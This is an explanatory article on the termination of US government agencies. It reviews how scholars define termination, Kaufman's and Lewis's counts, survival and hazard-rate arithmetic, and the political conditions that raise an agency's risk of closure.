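# How often government agencies and programs are terminated

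## What counts as terminating an agency or a program

Political scientists call the end of a government body its termination. This can happen when a legislature repeals the law that established a commission, a president dissolves a bureau by order, or a minister folds one unit into another. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to count how often it happens. In these counts, an agency is a named government organization with its own functions, such as a department, a bureau or a large office. A program is an activity that the government pays for, such as a grant scheme for rural clinics. It can continue after the agency that runs it closes, or move to another agency.

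Before researchers began counting terminations, most people with an opinion thought they almost never happened. According to the foreword to Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the belief that government bodies are nearly indestructible was entrenched among both scholars and casual observers, although little systematic evidence supported it. There was an argument for the belief, though.

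### The durability hypothesis

Simon, Smithburg and Thompson made the core argument in 1950. An agency's leaders depend on other people for money and legal authority, so they look for allies in the legislature, among the people the agency serves and among other groups with a stake in its work. With enough allies in the legislature, an agency can resist even the chief executive who nominally commands it. Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), and Theodore Lowi, in 1979, added that an agency's ties to clients and legislators grow stronger each year, so an old agency should be harder to terminate than a young one. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), turned this into the testable claim that the probability of termination is highest immediately after an agency's creation and falls steadily after that.

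The claim that few agencies are ever terminated is separate from the claim that an agency's risk of termination falls as it ages. The risk could fall with age even if most agencies were terminated young.

How often governments terminate agencies matters a good deal for bodies set up as a precaution against a security threat. If the threat turns out to be much smaller than the founders feared and nobody can close the office, its salaries and restrictions continue, and one mistaken assessment has consequences for decades. A legislator who expects this has a reason to oppose creating the office. Closing an agency that is still needed is also a serious mistake, because, according to Carpenter and Lewis, it is virtually impossible to recreate the same agency.

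### What ends and what carries on

When an agency is closed, some of its work usually continues elsewhere. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated transport, in 1995, but created the Surface Transportation Board inside the Department of Transportation to carry out the remaining functions. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) treats such transfers as the normal pattern, because Congress rarely gives up an activity once it has made it a federal responsibility.

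Programs can also outlive the agency that runs them. In 1996, when Republicans in Congress wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, Secretary Hazel O'Leary testified that the overwhelming majority of its programs would continue because they met lasting government obligations. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study of earlier proposals from the Reagan administration, which found savings of only $3.5 million, all from eliminating the secretary's office and staff. O'Leary was defending her department and had good reason to make abolition look pointless, but she was right that abolishing a department is different from ending its programs. Regulations can also outlast the office that wrote them, provided another office enforces them, and a legislature can repeal a regulation while leaving the office in place.

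Agencies can end in different ways. Congress can abolish an agency along with its work, as it very nearly did in 1995 when it eliminated the Bureau of Mines, its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence in the same round of cuts, but most of its people and tasks went to the United States Geological Survey, so its case is closer to a merger. Congress can also divide an agency's work. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, it abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board and split its regulatory duties among two new bodies and a restructured Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. When a program is consolidated, split or transferred but its activity continues in another form, the change counts as a mutation rather than a termination.

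Milder changes keep the organization in existence. The government may move it intact to a new parent organization, rename it, or refocus it on other tasks. The Tennessee Valley Authority began by working on flood control, soil erosion and hydroelectric power, and fifty years later it was a nuclear power producer under the same name.

The hardest case to classify is a body that still exists in law but lacks the staff, money or permission to do its work. This is de facto termination, whereas legal termination requires a law or order with the power to end the body. Carpenter and Lewis count only legal termination. They argue that de facto termination is rare and that deep budget cuts often precede formal abolition, so a legal count eventually includes many of these cases. This empirical assumption is reasonable for the postwar decades they studied, but in a period when governments disabled agencies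 without abolishing them, a legal count would miss the main form of termination.

An agency can also lose its authorization but keep its funding. The Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from American defense contractors, lost its authorization in 1976 when Congress failed to renew it, but Congress kept funding it until March 1979. In the meantime, according to *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (Libgober 2020), the board worked through its backlog, recovered more money than before, and even issued new rules of doubtful validity. Anyone coding the agency has to choose between 1976 and 1979 as the year it was terminated.

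### One office under several rules

In the following hypothetical case, whether an agency was terminated depends on the definition used. A legislature creates a Dam Inspection Office in the department of public works in 2001. In 2009 the legislature moves the office to the environment department, renames it the Water Safety Agency and adds flood forecasting to its duties. The director and all sixty engineers move with the office and continue inspecting dams.

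Kaufman looked for an unbroken boundary around a group of people. The Dam Inspection Office has kept that boundary, so by his test it still exists and is eight years old. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if the government eliminates it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. All three changed here, so under his rule the office was terminated in 2009 at the age of eight, and a new agency began the same day.

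Carpenter and Lewis use an updated version of Lewis's data but state a slightly different rule. An agency must be listed as terminated in the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, and must also have changed its name, functions, and personnel and organization. Under this rule, an office whose sixty engineers kept their jobs would seem not to count as terminated.

Real cases are just as hard to classify. Lewis treats the National Archives and Records Service of 1949 as a new agency because it had a new name, moved into the General Services Administration and took on new responsibilities over federal records, although it kept much of the character of its predecessor, the National Archives Establishment. The Social Security Administration became independent in 1994 and also took on some new responsibilities, but Lewis does not count it as new because it kept its name.

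Lewis argues that the loss of an organizational identity matters even when the function carries on, because structure shapes policy. Where an agency sits in the government, how deep political appointments reach into it and how close it is to the White House all affect what it does. This argument responds to the objection that a rule measures nothing important if a change of name can decide whether an agency counts as terminated. It is a good reason to record such changes, but a weaker reason to group them with the end of the Bureau of Mines.

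### The dispute over definitions

Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve studies published since 2000 and found that scholars were counting different events as terminations. They trace the disagreement to two views of what an agency is. In the political-control view, agencies are instruments of elected politicians, and any deliberate change to one is a political act worth recording. For example, the Dutch government changed the name of its air traffic service from "security" to "control" in 1998 to signal a shift from a domestic task to a shared European one. A scholar who holds this view can treat the renaming as the end of one form and the start of another. In the institutional-legacy view, an agency is an organization with its own history and its own interest in continuing. It ends only when it ceases to exist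 in any form, and any lesser change is adaptation. The Tennessee Valley Authority would therefore count as a single continuous organization in this view, but as a series of them in the political-control view.

Scholars' definitions of termination also vary with their methods. Statistical models require each agency to be coded as terminated or not in each year, and scholars who use them to study politicians tend to count more changes as terminations. Greasley and Hanretty, for example, include mergers, reorganizations and changes of name. Researchers can make finer judgments in case studies because they have space to argue each one. Kuipers and colleagues ranked the twelve studies from those whose rules favor stability to those whose rules favor discontinuity. They found that studies explaining survival by an agency's own characteristics were mostly at the stability end, while those explaining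 it by politics were at the other.

New governments often rename agencies. If renaming counts as termination, a change of government will seem to cause more terminations partly because of the definition. Political turnover may still endanger agencies, but that finding is most reliable where it holds under a strict definition of termination.

Kuipers and colleagues prefer to record "transitions" instead of "terminations", meaning every change of name, parent, level or legal autonomy, and every merger, split and abolition. Researchers who disagree about whether a renaming is trivial can then use the same data and choose whether to count it. In a companion encyclopedia entry, *Organizational Demography* (2017), Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll reserve "termination" for full abolition, merger with another organization, or a split into autonomous new ones. By that definition, the invented dam office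 went through a transition in 2009 but was not terminated.

Libgober asks whether an agency has really ceased to exist if its legal entity is gone but its former staff do the same work under a new one. He leaves the question open and studies what happened to the staff, which is easier to observe. He used some 200 million federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to follow people whose agencies Congress had closed after a perceived failure. Closure typically had no discernible effect on their employment, although it did hurt the Renegotiation Board's staff. The staff of the Commodity Exchange Authority, a futures regulator inside the Department of Agriculture that critics had also attacked for poor performance, moved in 1974 to a new and more powerful Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

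Both of those agencies legally ceased to exist, but Congress disbanded the staff of the first and, in Libgober's reading, promoted the staff of the second. Payroll records that show staff staying on do not prove that an agency's function continued, however, because an inspector who stays in federal employment may be doing entirely different work.

### Counting deaths over time

Even with an agreed rule for what counts as termination, the share of agencies terminated is hard to interpret without knowing how long they were at risk. Suppose a government founds 100 agencies on the same day, and each agency that survives to the start of a year has a 4% chance of being terminated during that year. That 4% is the hazard rate. After one year, 96 agencies remain. The next year's 4% applies to those 96, so about 92 remain after two years and 88 after three.

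The survival probability is the chance of still existing after a given number of years. With a constant yearly hazard *h*, it is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself once for each year:

S(t) = (1 − h)^t, so S(20) = 0.96^20 ≈ 0.44

After twenty years, about 44 of the 100 agencies remain and 56 are gone. Adding the yearly hazards, twenty times 4%, would give 80% gone, which is too high because the 4% applies each year only to the agencies that still exist. By year 25 the same sum would reach 100%, when in fact 36 agencies would remain.

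Hazard ratios, which later studies use, also need careful reading. A hazard ratio is the factor by which some condition multiplies the hazard rate. A ratio of 2 raises a yearly rate of 4% to 8%. After twenty years, about 19 of 100 agencies then remain instead of 44, so doubling the yearly risk raises the number of deaths from 56 to 81, which is less than double.

The shortcut also causes errors in reverse, when it is used to turn a total share into a yearly rate. The encyclopedia entry by Kuipers and colleagues reports that on average 54% of the bodies in the studies it covers ended during the study period, or about 1.5% a year. Yearly figures are needed to compare the studies, since one may run for two decades and another for most of a century. But Kuipers and colleagues calculate them by dividing the share by the number of years, which does not give the hazard rate. One study in their review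 found 109 terminations among 153 organizations in 23 years, which works out to 3.1% a year by division. A constant hazard would have to be about 5.3% a year to produce that many terminations, and higher still if some of the organizations opened partway through.

The same arithmetic shows that one half of the durability hypothesis can hold without the other. If the hazard is 8% in each of the first ten years and 2% in each of the next ten, risk falls with age, roughly as Downs and Lowi expected, but only about 35 of the 100 agencies reach year twenty, fewer than under the constant 4%. A falling hazard would not prove their explanation either. If half of the agencies were fragile from the start, with a 10% hazard, and half were sturdy, with a 1% hazard, the hazard for the whole group would start at 5.5% and drop to about 2% after twenty years because most of the fragile ones had gone, even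 though no single agency had become safer.

A study can also end while some agencies still exist. If 100 agencies each face a constant 4% chance of termination per year, about 44 will remain after twenty years, and the researcher will know only that they lasted at least that long. This is called right-censoring, and it affects 38% of the bodies in Lewis's count of agencies created from 1946 to 1997. Leaving out the survivors badly understates how long agencies last. In this example, the 56 terminated agencies lasted about nine years on average, but the expected lifespan of all 100 is 25 years. Hazard models avoid the error by counting each survivor among the agencies at risk for every year in which the researcher observed it. These models assume that every survivor will eventually be terminated, though Lewis grants that some may not be.

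Survivorship bias comes from the choice of sample. Suppose the government founds a second hundred agencies a year after the first, with the same 4% hazard, and a researcher uses two official directories, one printed on the day the first hundred opened and the other twenty years later. The later directory lists 46 of the second hundred. The other 54 were founded and terminated between the two printings and appear in neither directory, so the researcher finds no terminations among the second hundred. Lewis makes this objection to Kaufman's count of agencies from 1923 to 1973, which left out those that both began and ended between those dates.

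## Kaufman's count of agencies from 1923 to 1973

Herbert Kaufman, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, made the first well-known attempt to test the belief that government agencies are immortal by counting how many survived. In a 79-page book published in 1976, which he called a "pilot investigation", he listed the organizations inside the federal executive departments in 1923 and in 1973, then checked which of those on the first list still existed. Executive departments, such as Agriculture or the Treasury, are the large units of government whose heads sit in the president's cabinet. Kaufman sampled only units within these departments, so he left out independent bodies like the Interstate Commerce Commission.

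Under Kaufman's boundary test, a bureau that changed its name or moved to another department still counted as surviving. The 1923 list had about 175 organizations. By 1973, 27 of them (15%) no longer existed and 148 remained. With 246 new organizations, the 1973 list had 394. The two lists together included 421 different organizations.

The yearly hazard that turns 175 organizations into 148 over fifty years is:

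h = 1 − (148/175)^(1/50) ≈ 0.0033, or about 0.3% a year

At that rate, half of a group of agencies would still exist after two hundred years.

Kaufman concluded, in Lewis's summary, that agencies are "not immortal but generally quite durable". *Reason* magazine's review, *Are Government Organization Immortal?; Bureaucracy*, took Kaufman to have answered yes to the question in his title, although the literal answer was no, since 27 organizations had died. The reviewer, Melvin Barger, wanted a smaller government and complained that Kaufman did not seem especially upset by the prospect of a larger one. He quoted Kaufman's closing suggestion that the "only course open seems to go on as before".

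### Twenty-seven out of how many?

Lewis also misreports the count when he writes that Kaufman examined 421 agencies and found that only 27 had ended by 1976. All 27 were among the 175 organizations on the 1923 list. The other 246 entered the data only because they existed in 1973, so none of them could have been counted as ended.

Dividing 27 by 421 gives 6.4% instead of 15%. Over fifty years, 6.4% implies a yearly hazard of about 0.13%, well under half the correct rate. Using a fifty-year span also makes no sense for the newer organizations, since one founded in 1970 had been at risk for only three years. The error makes Kaufman's agencies seem even more durable than he found, and so exaggerates the contrast with Lewis's own, much higher figure for agencies created after 1946.

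Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, correctly give Kaufman's result as 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923. They then make a similar mistake about Lewis's 426 agencies, describing them as already existing in 1946, when the government created them between 1946 and 1997. Both mistakes come from confusing agencies that existed on one date with agencies founded over many years.

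### The comparison with business

Kaufman found that his agencies had a lower death rate than American businesses, which fits the common intuition that a company has to make money to survive and an agency does not. But the comparison is uneven, because the business failure rates include firms in their first years of trading, whereas all 175 of Kaufman's agencies had already survived long enough to be on his 1923 list.

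In *The mortality of companies*, Hamilton, West and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found a typical half-life of about a decade. That is a yearly hazard of nearly 7%, about twenty times the rate among Kaufman's agencies, although death means something different for companies than for agencies. If his 175 organizations had died that fast, only five or six would have been left in 1973.

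However, most listed companies that disappear are merged or acquired rather than liquidated. In these figures, a company counts as dead even if its factories and staff carry on under a new owner. Kaufman would have counted a bureau that moved intact into another department as alive, so some of the twentyfold gap comes from the definitions. It is hard to say how much without applying one rule to both groups and following the agencies from their founding, as one would a new firm.

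### Mistakes, enemies and luck

Kaufman suggested several reasons why agencies die. Agencies compete with one another for scarce resources, and some lose. People who failed to stop an agency's creation may try to destroy it once they have the power. Kaufman also wrote that agencies "expire because they make mistakes or become the victims of mistakes". Carpenter and Lewis connect this remark to the end of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board after the savings and loan crisis.

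Kaufman also thought that how an agency is created affects its chances of survival. A president can undo an executive order without asking Congress, but closing a statutory body normally requires another law. A statutory body also has more chances to gain supporters in Congress, because one committee authorizes its work and another approves its funding. Size may help, since a large agency has more employees and serves more people who would object to losing it. He suggested that survival also depends on how well an agency adapts to changes around it.

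As Lewis points out, Kaufman proposed many hazards but did not test whether any of them changed an agency's likelihood of termination. To test the effect of size, for example, he would have had to compare the death rates of large and small agencies while allowing for other differences between them. Even then, 27 deaths would have been too few to separate the effects of many causes.

Kaufman later put much less weight on adaptation. In *Time, Chance, and Organizations* (second edition, 1991), he argued that an organization's survival is largely a matter of luck. His 1976 count is at least compatible with that view. If all 175 agencies had been equally well run and each had faced the same 0.33% chance of ending every year, about 148 would still have reached 1973. Someone who studied these survivors of a depression and a world war might well conclude that they had a special ability to adapt,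 even though in this example they had none.

The example shows that long survival is poor evidence of skill, but it doesn't prove that luck explains the real result, because differences in adaptability could produce the same total. To find out whether adaptation helps, a researcher would need to measure it before anyone knew which agencies would survive. Otherwise it is too easy to call an agency adaptable because it lasted.

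### The agencies on neither list

Lewis correctly objects that Kaufman missed every agency founded after 1923 and closed before 1973. This omission does not affect the 0.3% figure for the organizations on the 1923 list, because Kaufman could see which of those had gone by 1973. It is a problem when someone applies the figure to a newly founded agency.

A rough calculation shows how many agencies could have been founded and terminated between the two counts, and so appear on neither list. Suppose the government founded the same number of agencies each year from 1924 to 1973, with the last group opening just before the second count, and that all of them faced the same constant hazard of termination. We can then calculate how many agencies the government would have had to found to leave the 246 newer organizations on Kaufman's second list.

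| Yearly hazard of newer agencies | Founded from 1924 to 1973 | Ended before the 1973 count | Deaths among all agencies, including the original 175 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.33% | 267 | 21 | 11% |
| 1% | 311 | 65 | 19% |
| 2% | 387 | 141 | 30% |
| 4% | 565 | 319 | 47% |

Kaufman would have had the same two lists under every row of the table. In the last row, the government founds about eleven agencies a year and more than half of them end before 1973, but Kaufman still counts 27 deaths among the original 175. Over the half century, 346 of 740 agencies would have ended. The yearly death rate for old and new agencies together would be about 2.2%, more than six times the rate for the original group.

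We can't tell from Kaufman's two lists which row is closest to the truth. Evidence from the 1930s suggests that the first row is too low, at least for that decade. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organizations founded in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 21 of them inside cabinet departments, and found that just over half lasted no more than twelve years. An organization that opened in 1935 and closed in 1947 would not appear on either the 1923 or the 1973 list. Boin and colleagues count mergers and splits as terminations, so Kaufman might have counted some of the short-lived organizations as surviving, but probably not nearly all of them.

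The original 175 agencies were also unusually durable, because any that had closed before 1923 were not on the first list. An agency founded in 1880, for example, had to survive 43 years to be included. If some agencies are fragile from the start, or if agencies are most likely to close in their early years, the count leaves out many of the agencies that were most likely to close.

Boin and colleagues add that Kaufman's sample leaned toward the core functions of the state. Governments are less likely to give up collecting taxes or conducting foreign relations than to abandon a new program for a particular industry. The federal government took on many more programs of that kind after 1923, so the death rate of the older organizations is a doubtful guide to that of the newer ones.

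Kaufman acknowledged that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity", as Boin and colleagues note. The fault lies more with later writers who applied his figure for established departmental organizations to government agencies in general.

The effect of Kaufman's restriction to executive departments is harder to assess, but Lewis argues that it probably made agencies look more durable than they are. He relies on Kenneth Meier's 1980 finding that regulatory agencies within cabinet departments had a more favorable environment than independent regulatory commissions. Departments can offer their bureaus some protection that independent commissions lack, so the commissions have to find their own allies.

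But Lewis found in 2003, as Boin and colleagues report, that an agency ran a significantly lower risk of termination if it stood outside the existing bureaucracy, had officials serving fixed terms and had party limits on appointments. Many independent commissions fit that description. If the finding holds for the years Kaufman studied, leaving out the commissions would have made agencies look less durable than they were. The exclusion limits what his figure can describe, but the direction of the error is uncertain.

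### Carpenter's reanalysis

Kaufman also charted the ages at which the agencies in his count ended. Such a chart can't show whether agencies become less likely to end as they age, because it leaves out the ones that survived. If 200 agencies reached age 20 and ten ended at that age, the risk at 20 would be 5%. If only ten reached age 80 and five ended then, the risk at 80 would be 50%, even though the chart would show half as many endings at that age.

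Daniel Carpenter returned to the question in a chapter on the lifetime of bureaus, published in 2000 in Diana Richards's collection *Political Complexity*. According to Lewis, Carpenter used Kaufman's data on the agencies that existed in 1923 and corrected for right-censoring. For agencies created between 1865 and 1923, he calculated product-limit estimates of the hazard by dividing the number that ended at each age by the number still at risk at that age.

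Carpenter found that the hazard rose at some ages and fell at others. This counts against the durability hypothesis, which predicts a steady fall. It also fits poorly with the simplest version of the luck explanation, in which an agency's chance of ending is the same at every age. Hamilton and colleagues did find a roughly constant hazard among listed companies.

Kaufman's explanation still leaves a good deal to chance. Agencies fail at unpredictable times, and a bad enough failure can lead politicians to close one. A researcher can therefore model his remark about mistakes by making the risk of termination at each age depend partly on when failures happen and how politicians respond.

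The reanalysis could not recover the agencies that Kaufman's lists had missed. An agency founded in 1900 is in the data only if it was still open in 1923, so its record contains no information about the risk of closing before age 23. Only agencies founded from about 1914 onward provide information about the risk in the first ten years, and they cover a small part of the period from 1865 to 1923. The estimates are therefore based on the least data for the youngest agencies, which matter most for the claim that new agencies are especially vulnerable.

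Carpenter also had few terminations to study. He used a subset of Kaufman's data, so he had at most 27, spread over ages that could exceed 100 years. If three agencies ended between the ages of 30 and 40, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average would run from about 0.6 to 8.8. A rise in the hazard at those ages could therefore reflect a real increase in risk, or just two or three closures that happened to fall close together. Lewis's postwar data, which follow agencies from their founding, contain 251 terminations.

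## Lewis's count of agencies created from 1946 to 1997

Lewis avoided the gap in Kaufman's lists by finding 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and recording which of them still existed in each calendar year. The dataset has 6,550 of these yearly records, including 23 for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions from 1972 to 1995.

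Lewis took the terminated agencies from an appendix to the *United States Government Manual* and the surviving ones from the index of the 1996–97 edition. The appendix goes back to March 1933, but many of its entries are not terminations. The 1995 version, *Federal Executive Agencies Terminated, Transferred, or Changed in Name*, puts all three kinds of change in a single alphabetical list. Lewis counted an agency as terminated only if it was fully abolished or if its name, location and functions all changed, so he dropped agencies that had only been renamed or moved whole into a larger organization.

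Lewis counted an agency as new if it had a new name and its functions differed from those of any existing agency. A single reorganization can therefore appear in his data as the end of one agency and the creation of another.

Lewis left out advisory commissions, multilateral bodies such as the Asian Development Bank, and quasi-official ones such as the Smithsonian Institution. He also left out educational and research institutions, such as the Air Force Academy and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and support offices that every cabinet department has, such as the inspector general's office. Anything too small for the Manual is missing too. The data include the Office of Economic Opportunity, a large part of President Johnson's War on Poverty, but not Learn and Serve America, a program inside a larger corporation.

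These exclusions probably lower the measured death rate. Temporary commissions often expire under the law that created them, as the Public Land Law Review Commission did in 1970 after six years. The exclusion of research bodies is harder to understand, because Lewis kept the Office of Technology Assessment and the National Biological Service, which he calls a science agency.

### Three closures of the 1990s

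Lewis opens with well-known closures, including those of the Bureau of Mines, the National Biological Service and the Interstate Commerce Commission. They differ a good deal in how much of each agency actually ended.

Congress founded the Bureau of Mines in 1910 after a series of disasters had killed hundreds of mine workers. By the 1990s it was mostly a research agency, working on miners' safety and pollution from abandoned mines. According to The Seattle Times' *Bureau Of Mines Buried Like Underground Cave-In* (1995), it had long-standing supporters in both parties, from West Virginia, Pennsylvania and the western states, but they could not save it when House Republicans moved to eliminate it. The agency, then 85 years old, had 90 days to shut down. The durability hypothesis would have predicted that an agency with its age and political support would survive.

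Some of the Bureau of Mines' work continued, even though its closure was the most thorough of the three. John Murphy, a scientist at the bureau's former research center in Pittsburgh, reported in *Update on the continuing functions of the former US Bureau of Mines* (1997) that about 1,200 employees lost their jobs in March 1996 and about 600, roughly a third of the staff, moved to other federal agencies. (The U.S. Department of the Interior put the number of dismissals at about 1,000.) Safety research in Pittsburgh and Spokane moved temporarily to the Department of Energy and then to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The Geological Survey took over much of the work on mineral statistics. Research centers in six other cities closed.

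Before Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it passed a transport budget that gave the commission no money after December 31, 1995. *Senate Report 104-176* (1995) describes the abolition bill as a response to that budget. The Senate's version would also have closed the Federal Maritime Commission a year later, but that commission survived. The final law, the *ICC Termination Act of 1995*, abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in its first title and created the Surface Transportation Board in its second.

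The board kept much of the commission's regulation of freight railroads, while trucking matters such as licensing and insurance went elsewhere in the Department of Transportation, according to the Surface Transportation Board's *Legal Resources*. A provision in the notes to the U.S. Code made the sitting commissioners members of the board for the rest of their terms. By Lewis's rule this is a termination because the name, location and functions all changed, even though the same people were still regulating the railroads in January 1996.

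The National Biological Service is a borderline case even under Lewis's rule. The interior secretary created it by order in 1993, under the name National Biological Survey. The United States Government Manual's *History of Agency Organizational Changes* (2020) records that another order moved it into the Geological Survey in September 1996 as the Biological Resources Division. Lewis does not count an agency as terminated if it moves whole into a larger one, so the service counts only because some of its people and functions did not move, though he writes that "most" did.

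Of the three agencies, only the National Biological Service can be among the terminations Lewis counted, because his dataset starts in 1946 and the other two were created in 1910 and 1887. The Bureau of Mines is still a good counterexample to the claim that agencies never die.

### How many agencies ended

By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies (59%) had ended. Lewis gives 62% in both the abstract and the text, but that would require 264 terminations. He also gives 38% as the share still alive, but 175 of 426 is 41%. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, gives 59%. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) also gives 59%, using a slightly revised dataset with 250 terminations among 423 agencies. The error is small and does not affect Lewis's conclusion that most of these agencies had ended.

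Dividing the 251 terminations by the 6,550 yearly records gives an average termination rate of about 3.8% a year, more than ten times the rate among Kaufman's agencies. If the rate were constant, half of new agencies would be terminated within about 18 years, and the average lifespan would be 26 years.

In 2004 Lewis gave a median duration of ten years and a mean of 14.5. These are poor estimates of how long agencies last, because they appear to count the years of surviving agencies only up to 1997. The longest duration he reports is 52 years, the full length of the study.

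Lewis says agencies founded before 1946 may have been more durable. Before 1933 the government more often created agencies by statute, which would have made them harder to close. But he also suspects that old agencies seem durable because people remember those that still exist and forget others, such as the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board.

### What raised the risk

Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares agencies of the same age, to find out which conditions put agencies at risk. Suppose 200 agencies reach their twelfth year, half under a president from the party that held the presidency when they were founded and half under a president from the other party. One of the 200 is terminated that year. If the president's party makes no difference, there is a 50% chance that it was an agency under the other party. If a president from the other party multiplies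 the hazard by 1.7, the chance is 1.7/(1.7 + 1), or 63%. The model makes this comparison for every termination and finds the multipliers that best fit the whole record.

In symbols, the hazard of an agency at age *t* is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying hazard at that age, each *x* is a condition (1 if it holds, 0 if not), and each *b* is its estimated coefficient. The hazard ratio for a condition is e^b. The underlying hazard cancels out of the comparisons, so Lewis did not have to assume a shape for it. This was useful because his tests of how the hazard changes with age were inconclusive.

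The table converts the main coefficients of his first model into hazard ratios. The 95% intervals come from his printed standard errors.

| Condition | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| President from the other party than at founding | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| House majority from the other party than at founding | 0.26 | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Same party holds presidency and Congress | 0.67 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
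| War | 0.96 | 2.6 | 1.9 to 3.6 |
| Creation by statute | −0.73 | 0.48 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Temporary design | 1.30 | 3.7 | 1.9 to 7.0 |

If agencies created by executive action faced a constant 4% annual hazard of termination, about 44 of 100 would remain after twenty years. With the hazard ratio of 0.48 for agencies created by statute, about 68 of 100 would remain. This fits Kaufman's argument that statutory agencies are harder to close.

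The effect of war is harder to interpret. Congress has often let presidents rearrange the government for a war effort, and Lewis thinks this explains the higher risk of termination in wartime. But he codes the Vietnam War as lasting from 1965 to 1975, and presidents also reorganized a good deal of domestic government in those years, so some of the effect may be due to the period rather than the war.

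Size made no clear difference. Lewis expected large agencies to be safer and used a separate line in the federal budget as a sign of size. The hazard ratio was 0.87, with an interval that easily includes 1. Using the size of the agency's first budget instead also showed no clear effect. The Wilson Quarterly reported that smaller agencies were more likely to vanish, but Lewis had expected this rather than found it.

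Lewis also found little support for Kaufman's idea that agencies compete for survival. The hazard was slightly lower in years when the number of agencies was growing fast. Lewis suggests that tax revenue was probably growing too, so a new agency did not have to take its budget from an old one.

### When the other party takes over completely

Lewis expected agencies to be most at risk when one party had controlled both the presidency and Congress at their creation and the other party now controlled both. His second model adds a term for this situation. He reports a combined effect of a 236% increase in the hazard of termination, making it about 3.4 times as high.

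This figure does not follow from the coefficients he prints. They are −0.14 for the new House majority, 0.41 for the new party in the White House, 0.56 for unified government and 0.75 for the extra term. In a Cox model the coefficients have to be added before converting them:

e^(−0.14 + 0.41 + 0.56 + 0.75) = e^1.58 ≈ 4.9

The increase is therefore about 385%. Lewis seems to have converted each coefficient to a percentage separately and then added the percentages. Unified government gives 75%, the new president's party 51% and the extra term 112%. These add up to 238%, close enough to his 236% for rounding to explain the difference. Elsewhere he says that the increase can exceed 260% in the first year of a new administration, and the same procedure gives almost exactly that, since a new administration adds 22%. Because hazard ratios multiply, he understated the effect implied by his estimates.

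But the 4.9 figure combines the effect of a change of party with that of unified government, which raises the hazard even when the founding party is in charge. It compares an agency under a unified government of the other party with one under divided government whose founding parties still hold the House and the White House. For an agency founded under one party's full control, it is more useful to compare unified government by the other party with a later year in which the founding party again has full control. The unified-government term then drops out, leaving e^1.02, or about 2.8.

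The estimate is also based on little evidence. Between 1946 and 1997, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress only in 1953 and 1954, so a complete switch of control affected just two sets of agencies. Those founded under Truman and a Democratic Congress were affected during these two years, and those founded during these two years were affected whenever Democrats later held the presidency and both chambers.

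When Lewis reran the model on the 247 agencies with known starting budgets, the coefficient for the extra term was 0.53 with a standard error of 0.43, so the data are compatible with no extra danger from a complete switch. The estimated effect of the president's party alone is based on many more cases, because 46% of the yearly records come from years when the other party held the White House.

Lewis also ran the analysis with left-right ideology scores in place of party. An agency's hazard of termination was 46% higher when the president's ideology had changed a lot since the agency's founding (one standard deviation above the average change) than when it had changed little (one standard deviation below). A comparable difference in the House raised the hazard by only 4%. With both party and ideology, a new president was a clearer danger to an agency than a new House majority.

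Lewis estimates that divided government lowers an agency's average risk of termination. But the three closures of the 1990s happened under divided government, when a new Republican Congress pushed for them and a Democratic president was willing to sign the legislation.

### Agencies that presidents find hard to control

Legislators who expect a future president to dislike an agency can design it to limit that president's influence. In his 2004 article, Lewis examined five ways to do this. Congress can create the agency by statute, give its leaders fixed terms, or limit how many of its appointees may come from one party. It can also exempt the agency from normal review by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), through which the president controls budget requests. It could also exempt an agency from presidential reorganization plans, which until the 1980s took effect unless Congress objected.

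Agencies with each of these features lasted longer. In a Cox model that included all five, the hazard ratio was 0.54 for creation by statute, 0.30 for exemption from budget review, 0.46 for party limits and 0.63 for fixed terms. The result for fixed terms was the weakest and passed only a lenient statistical test. For agencies outside the reorganization plans the ratio was 0.10, but Lewis advises caution because only one of them, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, ended.

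Lewis also used his findings to estimate an agency's chance of surviving fifty years. It was close to 60% for agencies exempt from budget review and 20% for the rest. Fixed terms raised the chance from 25% to 35%, and party limits more than doubled it. These figures are largely projections from a fitted curve, because only agencies founded in 1946 or 1947 could have reached fifty by the end of 1997.

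A board or commission without other protections had about twice the termination hazard of an agency under a single head. Lewis notes that critics had long called commissions slow and inefficient, which may have made them easier targets. But a commission with both fixed terms and party limits was expected to last about two and a half times as long as a single-headed agency with neither.

The way Lewis recorded exemptions may exaggerate their effect. He marked an agency as exempt from reorganization plans if it had ever been exempt. Independent regulatory agencies had this protection from 1946 to 1949 and again after 1977. A regulator founded in 1960 therefore counts as protected if it lasted until 1977, but not if it closed in 1970. Its survival explains its recorded protection, which is the reverse of what Lewis wants to show. The problem is milder for exemption from budget review, because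 most agencies with that exemption had it from the start. Some gained it later, and Lewis did not know when. Creation by statute does not have this problem because it is fixed when the agency begins.

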